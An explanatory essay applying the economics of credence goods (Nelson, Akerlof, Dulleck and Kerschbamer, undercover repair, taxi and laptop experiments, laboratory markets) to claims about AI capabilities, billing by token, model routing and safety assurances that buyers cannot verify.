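# AI capability claims that buyers cannot verify: credence goods, certification and liability

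## Why some claims about AI cannot be checked even after purchase

A credence good is a good or service with qualities that the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the textbook case, because the owner can see that the car runs again but still does not know whether the old part needed replacing. Economists have studied such markets since the early 1970s, mostly in medicine and the repair trades, because a seller who still knows more than the customer after the sale has an opportunity to cheat.

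Buyers can check some claims about artificial intelligence (AI) in an afternoon, but they can never check others, even after purchase. A company that sells access to a language model, a system that writes text in reply to requests, makes capability claims, which are statements about what the system can do and how well or reliably it does it. The company also tells customers which model answers them, how much computing they are paying for, and that the product is safe.

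### Search, experience and credence

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase from qualities that become apparent only later. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of the first, a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second, an experience quality. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase, with repair services as the typical case. Winand Emons gave a stronger example in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, where brake shoes that a mechanic changes too early work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A bad outcome can also mislead the buyer, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition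 at the last checkup and the dentist missed nothing.

The word "expensive" matters in that definition because a credence quality is often one that somebody could check, but at a price the buyer will not or cannot pay. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. The car owner could then take it to a second mechanic.

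Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates. In the first, customers can tell how well off they end up but do not know what they needed, as with the brake shoes. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot observe what they got, as with organic food or electricity from a low-emission source. Both situations occur in AI. The paper lists the provision of software among its prime examples, along with medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city.

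Only some qualities of an AI product are credence qualities. Nelson wrote about qualities, and a single product can have all three sorts. The size of a can of tuna is a search quality and its taste is an experience quality, but whether dolphins were harmed in catching it is a credence quality, because the buyer can't tell even after eating it. Customers of an AI subscription see the price before paying and learn the speed and tone of the replies within a day, but they may never find out while using it how often the system makes a disastrous mistake.

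### How a credence good differs from a used car

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the best-known account of badly informed buyers, addresses a different problem, in which owners of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Good and bad cars must then sell at the same price, so owners of good cars hold back from selling.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the asking price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys and the market disappears, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

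In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers know more than buyers because they have driven the car for a while. A buyer who gets a lemon also learns this by driving it, and can then complain, claim on a warranty or warn the neighbors. A driver who is sold brake shoes he didn't need never finds out, so he has no reason to complain. Bad sellers can drive out good ones in a credence market too, because buyers cannot recognize quality when they buy, but these buyers don't discover the problem later.

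Nelson's own theory shows what that correction is worth. He wrote a seller's profit as

(P − AC)·I + (P − AC)·I·P(R) − A

where P is the price, AC the average cost of production, I the number of initial sales, P(R) the probability that a first-time buyer comes back, and A the cost of advertising. Truthful advertising raises P(R), because buyers who got what they expected return. That is the main control that buyers have over experience qualities, and Nelson thought it a limited one: the maker of a stomach remedy will call it the most soothing on the market whether or not it is. For a credence quality even this control fails. Buyers cannot compare the claim with the product, so P(R) does not depend on whether the claim was true.

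### Four kinds of claim about AI

Claims about AI systems fall roughly into four kinds, according to what a buyer would have to observe to check them. The first concerns the correctness of one answer, such as whether a summary of a contract left out a clause. The second concerns average performance on the buyer's own work, such as the share of customer letters that the system sorts correctly. The third concerns what the vendor supplied and billed, including which model replied and how much text or computing the customer paid for. The fourth concerns rare or catastrophic failures, and includes safety assurances, which are developers' statements that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm or that its safeguards work.

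| Claim | What the buyer sees before purchase | What the buyer sees after use | What the buyer may never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of one answer | Demonstrations, or a few trial questions | The answer, and its result where it has a visible one | Whether an answer that nobody checked was right |
| Average performance on the buyer's work | Published scores on other people's tasks | A record of successes and errors, if someone keeps and grades it | The error rate in ungraded work |
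| What the vendor supplied and billed | The name of the model and a price list | The reply and the invoice | Which model ran, and how much computing it used |
| Rare or catastrophic failures | A safety assurance, perhaps with the developer's own test results | In most cases, a stretch of time without a failure | How likely a failure was all along |

The first two kinds differ more than they seem to, because a buyer may have good evidence that a system is right 95 times in 100 and still not know which five answers are wrong.

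Supply and billing come closest to the organic food case, with a further complication that Dulleck and colleagues describe for credence goods in general. More quality is always worth more to the buyer of an experience good, but the buyer of a credence good notices no benefit from quality beyond what the problem requires. A small, cheap model may answer an easy question with the same correct reply as a large one, so the customer cannot tell from the reply which model wrote it or whether the large one was necessary.

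Claims about rare failures don't fully fit the definition of a credence good, because the seller in a classic credence market knows the quality of what it sells. An AI developer knows more than its customers about how it trained and tested a system, but it may not know the chance of a failure that has never happened. It can still claim more than its evidence supports.

### An experiment on judging an algorithm by using it

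In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested whether people learn how good an algorithm is by using it repeatedly. They recruited 1,263 people in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants had 60 seconds to guess how many dots an image contained, with between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count. They then saw the same image with an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. They did this for 16 rounds, each with a new image. A perfect guess earned 15 cents, and each dot of error reduced the payment by a fiftieth of a cent.

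The algorithm was deliberately inaccurate. It counted the dots in three patches at the edge of the image and scaled up the average, but the dots clustered in the middle, so its estimate was always too low. Nobody told the participants this. The baseline group never learned how the algorithm worked or what the right answer was.

In that baseline group, second guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's number than first guesses in all 16 rounds, and the difference was statistically significant in 15 of them. The group did not learn to stop following the algorithm. Even participants whose first guess lay between the algorithm's number and the true value moved toward the algorithm, which cost them money. Biermann and colleagues concluded that people can perceive algorithmic advice as a credence good.

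That reading needs some care, because many people did well to follow the algorithm. In the first round the true number was roughly 1,600, the algorithm's estimate about 600 and the typical first guess about 400 (the experimenters reported logarithms, so these are approximate). The algorithm was inaccurate but still beat the average participant. The stronger evidence is the behavior of participants whose first guesses were closer to the truth than the algorithm's estimate. The same economists have since grown more cautious. In a revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), they moved the credence-good analysis to an appendix and wrote that they did not put much emphasis on it, because such results depend heavily on the task.

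In the other groups, participants who saw the true number after every round relied less on the algorithm and guessed better. Those who got an explanation of how it sampled the image also relied on it less, but their guesses got worse because they had noticed a bias without being able to correct it. The decline in accuracy was smaller once the experimenters excluded implausibly low guesses, and the 2025 version concludes only that explanation did not help. That version also reports on another 302 people who got both the explanation and the true answers, while the images alternated between ones that suited the algorithm and ones that did not. These participants followed the algorithm's advice more closely when it was good.

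The advice looked like a credence good when participants never learned the true answers, and somewhat more like an experience good when they did. The second comparison slightly overstates how much feedback helped people judge the advice, because the experimenters suspected that the true answers helped mainly by giving people a better starting point for the next guess. In the 2022 version, they doubted that participants had come to understand the algorithm any better.

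### The case for treating AI as an experience good

Many AI buyers do find out whether a vendor's claims are true, and this is the best reason to doubt that AI is a credence good. A programmer can run the code an AI system writes, and a shop can see whether its chatbot's customers come back angry. Buyers can also try a system on their own work before they commit, read independent test results, and switch to a competitor if the system disappoints. If that is enough, AI is an experience good, one whose quality buyers can judge through use, and the need for repeat business will keep vendors roughly honest.

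The objection seems basically right for average performance on routine tasks with visible outcomes. A buyer can learn a good deal from a few hundred graded examples, and a vendor whose system sorts letters badly will lose the account. But buyers have to keep score, and people are not very good at it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants work through three tasks of ten rounds each, and in every round they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality. Without any information about the systems, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they improved only slightly over the rounds. This is partly because the experimenters simulated a market so large that experience with one system was little help in judging the next. A customer who stays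 with one vendor should learn faster.

Buyers may also overvalue AI advice from the start. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two forecasting experiments in which participants overpaid, offering the most money for stock forecasts from an algorithm, although these were no better than forecasts from financial experts or peers. This happened even though stock prices are among the easiest outcomes to observe.

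Whether it is practical for a buyer to check a single AI answer depends on how much work checking takes compared with doing the task. A buyer will notice when code crashes but may miss a security hole in code that runs. To verify the summary of a long contract, somebody has to read the contract, which is the work the buyer was paying to avoid.

Trials help much less with supply and billing. A vendor can serve the advertised model during the trial and a cheaper one afterwards, a practice called model substitution. Independent testers can evaluate only the model the vendor serves them. The option to switch vendors does not protect customers who have not noticed a problem.

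The objection is weakest for rare failures. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 requests, a trial of 500 requests will most likely show no failures, so the buyer cannot distinguish it from a system that never fails. A year of use without trouble leaves the same doubt about even rarer failures. Refusing to buy again punishes the vendor only after an accident, when the loss may far exceed the value of the contract and may have fallen on people who never bought the system.

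### Three buyers

The problem also depends on who is buying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who can perform the diagnosis may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The two groups differed in their ability to judge whether an operation was necessary.

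A consumer who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease is close to a pure case of a buyer who cannot check quality even after purchase. People ask such questions because they lack the knowledge to answer them, and they would need that knowledge to grade the reply. They can judge speed, tone and convenience, and they can read published tests if they know where to look.

A firm with its own testing staff can check claims far better. Before it signs, it can run several vendors' systems on past cases with known outcomes and measure their average performance, which turns an experience quality into something close to a search quality. It can also check a sample of individual answers every month. A firm that merely has many users may overestimate how well it can judge a system. Biermann and colleagues warn that organizations cannot rely on individual decision-makers for good feedback on an advising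 algorithm, and suggest that the organization itself audit the system and systematically challenge it. Even a capable testing team sees only what the vendor's servers return, and it cannot run enough trials to measure the rarest failures.

For most office work, a government buying AI systems is in much the same position as a large firm, but it can also legislate. It can require a vendor to open its billing records, or to hand over a system and internal test results before release. Officials can then check claims about what was supplied and examine some of the safety evidence. A government also has more reason to ask for this access, because it is responsible for people outside the contract whom a catastrophic failure would hurt. But officials can learn from the developer's files at most what the developer knows, and for some failures neither side yet has a conclusive test.

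## How a better-informed seller profits: the standard model with numbers

Sellers who know more than their customers can profit from it only at certain prices. A mechanic gains from a needless repair only if it earns more than the right one and customers who suspect this still come to the garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model in 2006 to work out when such sellers cheat, and later experimenters built on it.

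### The seller's choices

In the model, a buyer has a problem but doesn't know how serious it is. The problem is large with probability *h* and small otherwise. Sellers post a price for a cheap service and a price for an expensive one. The buyer compares prices and picks a seller, who diagnoses the problem, provides either service and charges either price. The expensive service solves both kinds of problem, but the cheap one solves only small problems. The buyer gains *v* from a solved problem and nothing from an unsolved one.

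A dishonest seller can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means providing the cheap service for a large problem, which stays unsolved. Overtreatment means providing the expensive service for a small problem. Overcharging means providing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, while overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, until high bills lead people to put off repairs. Overtreatment tempts only a seller who cannot overcharge, because a mechanic who can bill for a new engine without fitting one has no reason to fit it.

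Of the four combinations of problem and service, buyers notice only undertreatment, because the car still won't run.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result depends on four assumptions:

- **Similar buyers.** All buyers have the same chance of a large problem and gain the same from a solution.
- **Commitment.** The buyer stays with the seller who made the diagnosis, as a driver does once the transmission is in pieces on the garage floor.
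- **Verifiability rule.** The buyer can see which service the seller provided, so the seller cannot overcharge.
- **Liability rule.** The seller must solve the problem, so the seller cannot undertreat.

If the first two conditions and either of the rules hold, sellers choose prices that remove all the waste. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that sellers' better information alone cannot explain cheating.

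### Without rules, half the value disappears

The standard numbers come from the laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. Erlei and Meub (2026) use a slightly simpler version in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Four sellers compete for four buyers. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, the two services cost the seller 2 and 6, and half of all problems are large. Diagnosis is free and prices are whole numbers. A buyer who stays out of the market gets an outside option of 1.6, and a seller without customers gets nothing. Buyers and sellers care only about their own money, but a seller who would earn the same by cheating acts honestly.

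If every buyer got the right service, the average cost would be 4 and the average gain 10. That leaves 6 per buyer to share, or 24 in total.

With neither rule in force, a seller earns most by always providing the cheap service and charging the higher price. Buyers expect this and know that the cheap service will solve their problem half the time, so at a price *p* they expect a gain of (1 − *h*)*v* − *p*, or 5 − *p*. They buy only if this is at least 1.6, so the highest whole-number price they will accept is 3. Competition also pushes the price down to 3, the lowest that still earns sellers a profit.

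Each seller then makes 1 per customer. A buyer with a small problem ends up with 7, and a buyer with a large problem pays 3 for nothing, so buyers average 2. Total income is 12, half of what was possible. The buyers predict the cheating correctly and pay a price that allows for it, so nobody is deceived. The loss comes from the large problems left unsolved, each of which would have cost a seller 6 to solve and been worth 10 to the buyer.

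### Why equal markups make a seller honest

Under the verifiability rule, the seller must charge for the service actually provided. The temptation now depends on the markup, which is the price of a service minus its cost. A seller will always provide the service with the higher markup, whatever the diagnosis. Buyers who know the costs can therefore predict a seller's conduct from the price list. In each of these three lists the seller earns 1 per customer:

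| Price of cheap service | Price of expensive service | Markups | What the seller provides | Buyer's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 and 0 | Always the cheap service | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 and 1 | Always the expensive service | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | Whichever service the problem needs | 5 |

Honest service leaves the buyer with an average of 5, which is 10 minus the average price of 5. Buyers all choose the third list, so prices settle at 3 and 7 and total income reaches 24. The seller is honest when both services earn the same markup, *p*ₕ − *c*ₕ = *p*ₗ − *c*ₗ, where *p* is price, *c* is cost, and h and l mark the expensive and cheap services.

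In the first row, a price cut leaves the buyer worse off. A seller who cuts the price of the expensive service from 7 to 6 earns nothing on it and so will never provide it. The buyer's average income falls from 5 to 2. Most players in the laboratory did not set equal markups.

Sellers choose honest prices out of self-interest, even without competition, because a seller with market power collects most of the gains from trade and so loses most if distrust reduces them. In the experimenters' version with one seller per buyer, the seller charges 6 for the cheap service and 10 for the expensive one, and earns 4 from either. If its prices made the expensive service more profitable, buyers would pay at most 8 and the seller would earn 2. If they made the cheap service more profitable, buyers would pay at most 3 and the seller would earn 1.

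Equal markups only remove the reason to cheat, so the result depends on assuming that an indifferent seller provides the service the buyer needs. Where both rules apply, the seller can have a stronger incentive to be honest. A lower markup on the expensive service makes overtreatment less profitable than providing the cheap service, while the liability rule prevents undertreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see taxi fares as an approximation of this, because the fixed part of the fare rewards drivers for taking many passengers on short routes.

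### One price under liability

Under the liability rule alone, the seller must solve the buyer's problem but can charge either price for either service. Sellers provide the cheapest service that works and always charge the higher price, *p*, so buyers look only at that price. A buyer expects to gain 10 − *p*, and the seller's average cost is 4. Competition brings *p* to 5, which leaves 5 for the buyer and 1 for the seller, and total income is again 24.

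The seller still overcharges in the formal sense, because it bills for the expensive service even when it provides the cheap one. This does no harm, because buyers in effect pay a fixed price for a solution. The seller makes 3 on a small problem and loses 1 on a large one, much as an insurer does.

| | No rule | Verifiability rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 3 | 3 and 7 | 5 |
| Large problems | Unsolved | Solved | Solved |
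| Buyer's average income | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Seller's average profit per buyer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total income | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Outside option above which buyers leave | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The last row follows from the buyer's income. Without rules, the best a buyer can expect is 2, at a price of 3. If staying away is worth more than that, only a price of 2 or less could attract buyers. At 2, a seller just covers the cost of the cheap service, so no seller gains from trading and trade stops, even though honest trade would create 6 per buyer. If prices did not have to be whole numbers, competition would push the price almost to 2, and buyers would leave once staying away was worth more than 3.

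In the original experiment, a seller who makes no trade also receives 1.6. With one seller per buyer and no rules, trade should stop completely, because the seller earns at most 1 at any price buyers accept. Competition restores most of the trade, since a seller can serve several buyers at once, but the service remains inadequate.

### Whether repeat business helps

A buyer who returns to the same seller can punish bad service by going elsewhere. Erlei and Meub show why this threat should have no effect over 16 rounds if everyone knows that the sixteenth is the last and buyers know only how sellers treated them personally. In round 16 a seller has no future business to protect and will cheat, and buyers expect this. Good service in round 15 therefore earns no trust in round 16, so sellers cheat in round 15 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

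The argument can fail when sellers compete. Dulleck and colleagues found additional equilibria (stable patterns of behavior) in which some sellers charge 5 instead of 3 for the first nine rounds and treat buyers well often enough to justify the higher price. Near the end, all sellers cheat and charge the same price, so buyers lose nothing by returning to a seller who served them well earlier. These late sales are still profitable, and the prospect of them can keep a seller honest in the early rounds.

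An open-ended relationship also changes the prediction, because there is no known last round to reason back from. Fong, Liu and Meng (2022), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, study a case in which buyer and seller would not trade if they met only once. Repeated dealing builds some trust, because buyers can monitor the seller by sometimes rejecting a recommendation. But it never achieves the best possible outcome, although it can for experience goods. The monitoring is inefficient because buyers who reject a recommendation may go without a service they need.

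Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that if word of bad service spreads, it may restrain sellers even when each customer buys only once. But customers can report only what they notice, and in this model they notice unsolved problems but not unnecessary work. Repeat dealing can also give sellers new ways to cheat. In the model of *Doing Less for More* (2025), sellers can undertreat at first to draw buyers in, because buyers readily accept a cheap recommendation. Overtreatment can occur in the same market. Access to buyers' diagnosis histories reduces the undertreatment.

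### Second opinions and unequal buyers

The commitment assumption matters most for the single price of 5 under liability, where buyers with small problems subsidize those with large ones. Suppose a new seller offers to fix small problems for 3 and turns everyone else away. Buyers who try this specialist first pay 3 half the time, and otherwise pay 5 elsewhere plus the cost of a second diagnosis. If a diagnosis costs less than 2, this is cheaper on average than going straight to a general seller. The general sellers are then left with large problems, which cost them 6 each, so they have to raise their price. Every problem still gets solved, but half the buyers pay for two diagnoses. Equal markups are less vulnerable to this kind of undercutting because each price is already close to the cost of its service.

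Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that the assumption of similar buyers never strictly holds. If buyers' risks differ and one seller dominates, that seller may give honest advice to low-risk customers and sell the expensive service to high-risk customers without a serious diagnosis. In their model, competition removes this problem. But in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) find no equilibrium without fraud, even in a competitive market, when customers differ in patience and in how burdensome they find shopping around, and sellers can't observe either. The no-fraud result is probably best read as a benchmark for what prices can achieve under good conditions.

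### AI vendors that decide how much work a request gets

The standard model fits AI best where the vendor decides how much computing each request needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a router that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length, depending partly on how complex the request seems. The router's choice corresponds to the seller's diagnosis, and the two AI models correspond to the cheap and expensive services.

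According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, the model determines whether to reason before answering and for how long. Customers pay for every token of this reasoning (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word), even if they see only a summary or none of it. They can set an effort level, which guides the amount of reasoning without fixing it, and a hard cap on total output. Each response includes a count of the reasoning tokens, but this count works like a verifiability rule only if the customer can trust it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) argues that billing by the token gives vendors a reason to overstate the count.

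Even when the vendor counts tokens honestly, billing by the token generally doesn't produce equal markups. A vendor that adds 25 percent to its costs would sell services costing 2 and 6 for 2.50 and 7.50, and earn three times as much on the expensive one. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same margin. A vendor can answer questions with 70 percent accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90 percent accuracy at a cost of $1, and the customer values each percentage point at 2 cents. The extra accuracy is worth 40 cents but costs 75 cents to produce, so it is wasteful. The vendor still prefers to provide it, because its profit rises from about 6 cents to 25 cents. The customer's gain falls from about $1.09 to $0.55, but the customer stays because the only competitor offers a gain of at most 38 cents.

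This is overtreatment. Customers in the example suffer it even though they know each vendor's average accuracy, because competition is too weak to prevent it. In experiments with small Llama and Qwen models and models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the best achievable total of customer and vendor gains was up to 19 percent higher than the market's. That figure depends on an assumed 25 percent profit margin and assumed values for accuracy, so it shows that the loss can be substantial but does not measure what real customers lose.

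A seller's incentive to oversell also depends on its spare capacity. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that when a seller is working at full capacity, the true cost of a service includes the other customers turned away. An AI vendor whose servers are full gives up other sales for every extra token it spends on a request, so a uniform price per token can leave it indifferent between long and short answers. A vendor with idle servers gains from longer answers because they don't displace other sales.

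A flat monthly subscription reverses the seller's incentive. The customer pays the same whichever AI model replies, so the seller earns a higher markup on the cheaper service, and without a liability rule the standard model predicts undertreatment. The seller has some reason to avoid this, at least where users notice poor answers. OpenAI says the router learns from signals that include measured correctness and how often users switch models themselves.

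Customers can also make the diagnosis themselves. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a service in which the vendor sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and the user can keep the default, change it or leave. A user who keeps the default because it's hard to choose a better setting is still relying on the vendor's diagnosis.

### Where the fit is poor

In the standard model, the buyer always finds out whether the problem was solved. A customer who never checks an AI's answer may not find out, and then can't detect undertreatment any more than overtreatment. Such a customer won't know to switch sellers or make a liability claim. Dulleck and Kerschbamer recognize a similar difficulty in medicine, where a treatment can fail by chance and a court often cannot measure whether it worked.

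The equal-markup result also requires buyers to know what each service costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. An AI company's customers can read its price list, but they can't calculate its markups without knowing what it spends to produce a token. The model also assumes that the seller diagnoses every problem perfectly, whereas an AI vendor may misjudge a request without intending to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out differences in sellers' skill and effort because these occur in many other markets too.

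General performance claims fit the model less well. A vendor that says its system sorts 95 percent of letters correctly is describing its product, not diagnosing the buyer's problem and choosing between two services. The buyer knows what the job is, and every customer may receive the same system. The hidden fact is the product's quality, as in Akerlof's used-car market, so models of sellers who decide whether to disclose quality are a better guide. Equal markups cannot make such a claim honest, because the vendor can exaggerate the accuracy of a single product at a single price. Proof of which model ran would not be enough either, since the buyer still would not know how often that model is wrong.

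## What experiments in repair, taxi, medical and simulated markets found

To count how often experts cheat, a researcher has to know what the customer needed. Economists therefore usually create the problem themselves. They loosen a cable or choose a taxi route of known length, send an undercover customer, and compare the service and the bill with what an honest seller would have provided. In the laboratory they also set the market's rules, so they can test the standard model's predictions one at a time.

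### What undercover customers paid

The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru, drained some of its coolant and took it to 40 garages. Following a memorized script, he told each garage that the car had failed to start a few times and asked for a thorough inspection. According to *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a blog post about the experiment, mechanics at only 27 garages told him about the loose cable and 11 mentioned the coolant. Dulleck and colleagues cite an earlier version of Schneider's study as substantial evidence of overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging, although a careless mechanic could miss both faults without meaning to cheat.

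A taxi experiment in Athens separated cheating from incompetence more clearly. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013), five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, playing three roles. In the first role, the passenger named the destination in Greek. In the second, he added that he didn't know the city. In the third, he said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare system either.

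Most drivers were honest with everyone, but how the others cheated depended on what the passenger seemed not to know. Drivers hardly ever took apparent locals on detours, while the other two groups' detours were about twice as long on average. Drivers overcharged about 20 percent of English speakers and about 5 percent of Greek speakers, whether or not the Greek speakers knew the city. The journal article, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), estimates that ignorance of the fare system made a manipulated bill about 15 percentage points more likely, and finds no effect of how rich the passenger looked.

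### Whether customers can protect themselves

The taxi results suggest that customers should try to sound well informed. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this at German computer repair shops. They bought 12 refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so the machines beeped and would not start. The repair is to push the modules back in. In a later survey of 30 shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose.

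A website that interprets such beeps lists two likely causes, the memory modules and the main board. The experimenters therefore varied what the customer wrote to the shop before dropping off the laptop. Some customers passed on the right guess, some passed on the wrong one, and others gave only a price limit that roughly matched the cost of one repair or the other. The averages come from 117 shops:

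| What the customer told the shop | Average price in euros |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | 38 |
| "Probably the memory modules" (right) | 45 |
| "Go ahead if it costs less than 50 euros" | 47 |
| "Probably the main board" (wrong) | 85, or 67 without one bill of 450 |
| "Go ahead if it costs less than 200 euros" | 87 |

The right guess didn't save the customer any money, and the wrong guess was expensive. Shops added services that the laptop didn't need in 10 of the 46 cases with a wrong guess or a high limit, but in only 5 of the other 71. Almost a third of the shops given the 50-euro limit exceeded it. Since a customer can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that mentioning a guess is, on average, a costly mistake. They stress that the laptop's fault was simple.

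Cheating was fairly common even when the customer said nothing. An honest bill should have come to about the diagnosis fee, which averaged 36 euros at the shops where the economists could find it. Forty-two percent of shops charged more than that average, though this is only a rough measure of cheating because fees differ between shops.

Customers fared even worse when somebody else was paying. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the average bill was about 70 euros, but it was more than 80 percent higher when the shop heard that an insurer would cover it. Most of the difference came from unneeded parts and inflated working hours. When the team asked 15 shops for an explanation, most chose the answer that insured customers worry less about cost. Taxi passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 13 percent more likely to pay too much.

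The threat of a second opinion has not helped much either. Kerschbamer and colleagues describe a field experiment on dentists by Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, in which an undercover patient told some dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists give free advice. Overtreatment fell only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test in Germany, customers who told a computer shop that they had already visited a competitor got neither better repairs nor lower prices. This may be because a customer who has already paid for two diagnoses is unlikely to seek a third.

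### Repeat business and online ratings

Schneider also tested whether the prospect of future business makes mechanics more honest. He compared visits by customers who seemed likely to return with visits by those who seemed to be passing through, and found no significant difference. This fits the theory, because a mechanic has little to fear from a customer who won't notice the cheating.

Repeat business matters more where customers can see a result. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) studied vehicle emission inspections in California, which a car either passes or fails. Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives inspectors a strong incentive to please drivers, but not necessarily to inspect accurately, since drivers whose cars pollute too much also want to pass.

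Online ratings were a better guide to repair prices than might be expected for a service that customers can't judge. In a second round, Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same broken laptops to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with below-median ratings charged an average of 60 euros, compared with 43 euros at shops above the median. Reviewers wrote mostly about friendliness and whether the repair worked, and much less about price. Shops that did well on friendliness and working repairs also seem to have charged less for work that customers couldn't judge.

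The evidence is not overwhelming, as the price difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. The difference also depended on the reviews being genuine. Among reviews that the review site Yelp sets aside as less reliable, the relationship was reversed, and more positive reviews went with higher prices.

### The laboratory test of the standard model

Dulleck and colleagues switched a liability rule on and off in a laboratory, which is hard to do in a field experiment. Their 936 student participants played buyers and sellers in groups of eight for 16 rounds and earned an average of 14 euros. The experiment independently varied whether the liability rule applied, whether a verifiability rule applied, whether buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and whether each buyer faced a single seller or chose among four. This gave 16 versions of the market.

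In the table, efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that the group achieved, after subtracting what its members could have earned by staying out of the market. Undertreatment is the share of large problems that sellers left unsolved.

| Market | Rule | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller per buyer | None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| | Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
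| | Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Four competing sellers | None | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| | Verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| | Liability | 99% | Impossible | 92% |
| Four competing sellers whom buyers can recognize | None | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| | Verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| | Liability | 98% | Impossible | 96% |

The liability rule worked about as well as the theory predicted. Buyers earned about twice as much under it, although they paid somewhat more. When each buyer faced a single seller, the average price was 7.77 with the rule and 7.08 without it. The computer prevented sellers from choosing the cheap service for a large problem, so the experiment measures the value of a perfectly enforced rule.

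In theory, the verifiability rule should have produced full efficiency, but in markets with one seller per buyer it made no difference. One reason is that only about 4 percent of price lists had equal markups, which remove the seller's incentive to cheat. Sellers most often charged 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which splits the gains evenly between buyer and seller if the seller is honest. But at those prices the seller earns 4 on the cheap service and only 2 on the expensive one, and so earns more by providing the cheap service even when the buyer needs the expensive one.

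When sellers charged 4 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, they made the same profit on either, yet they still overtreated 38 percent of the buyers with small problems. At those prices, a seller who provides the cheap service to such a buyer earns 2 while the buyer earns 6. If the seller provides the expensive service instead, both earn 2. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than their customers, and equal markups let them avoid this without losing money. In a companion experiment with fixed prices, only a minority of sellers behaved as purely self-interested people would.

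Such motives also helped buyers. With no rules and one seller per buyer, 27 percent of sellers gave every customer the right service in all 16 rounds, although the theory predicted no trade. Buyers still trusted sellers too much, earning an average of 1.00 per round when they could have earned 1.60 by staying out of the market. They learned from bad experiences, but slowly, because a buyer with a small problem never found out that the seller would have cheated on a large one.

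Letting buyers recognize sellers raised trade in this market from 45 to 63 percent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent of the cases where it was possible. Undertreatment didn't fall, and buyers earned slightly less than before. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that letting sellers build a reputation may even make buyers too trusting. They note that reputation had a large effect in similar experiments on experience goods, perhaps because buyers in those markets detect every case of cheating.

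When no rule applied, competition among sellers reduced prices by about a quarter but did not reduce cheating. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, because falling prices left sellers little room to compete on quality. Evidence from real repair shops is mixed. Rasch and Waibel analyzed undercover tests of garages by the German automobile association and found that stronger competition reduced the incentive to overcharge. In the laptop experiment, the number of rival shops within five kilometers was practically unrelated to the price.

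Where sellers competed and buyers could recognize them, efficiency in this experiment was 46 percent with the verifiability rule and 14 percent without it. Most real markets are closer to this setting than to the one with a single anonymous seller, so the usual summary, that liability works and verifiability doesn't, slightly understates how well verifiability works.

### The same markets with AI buyers and sellers

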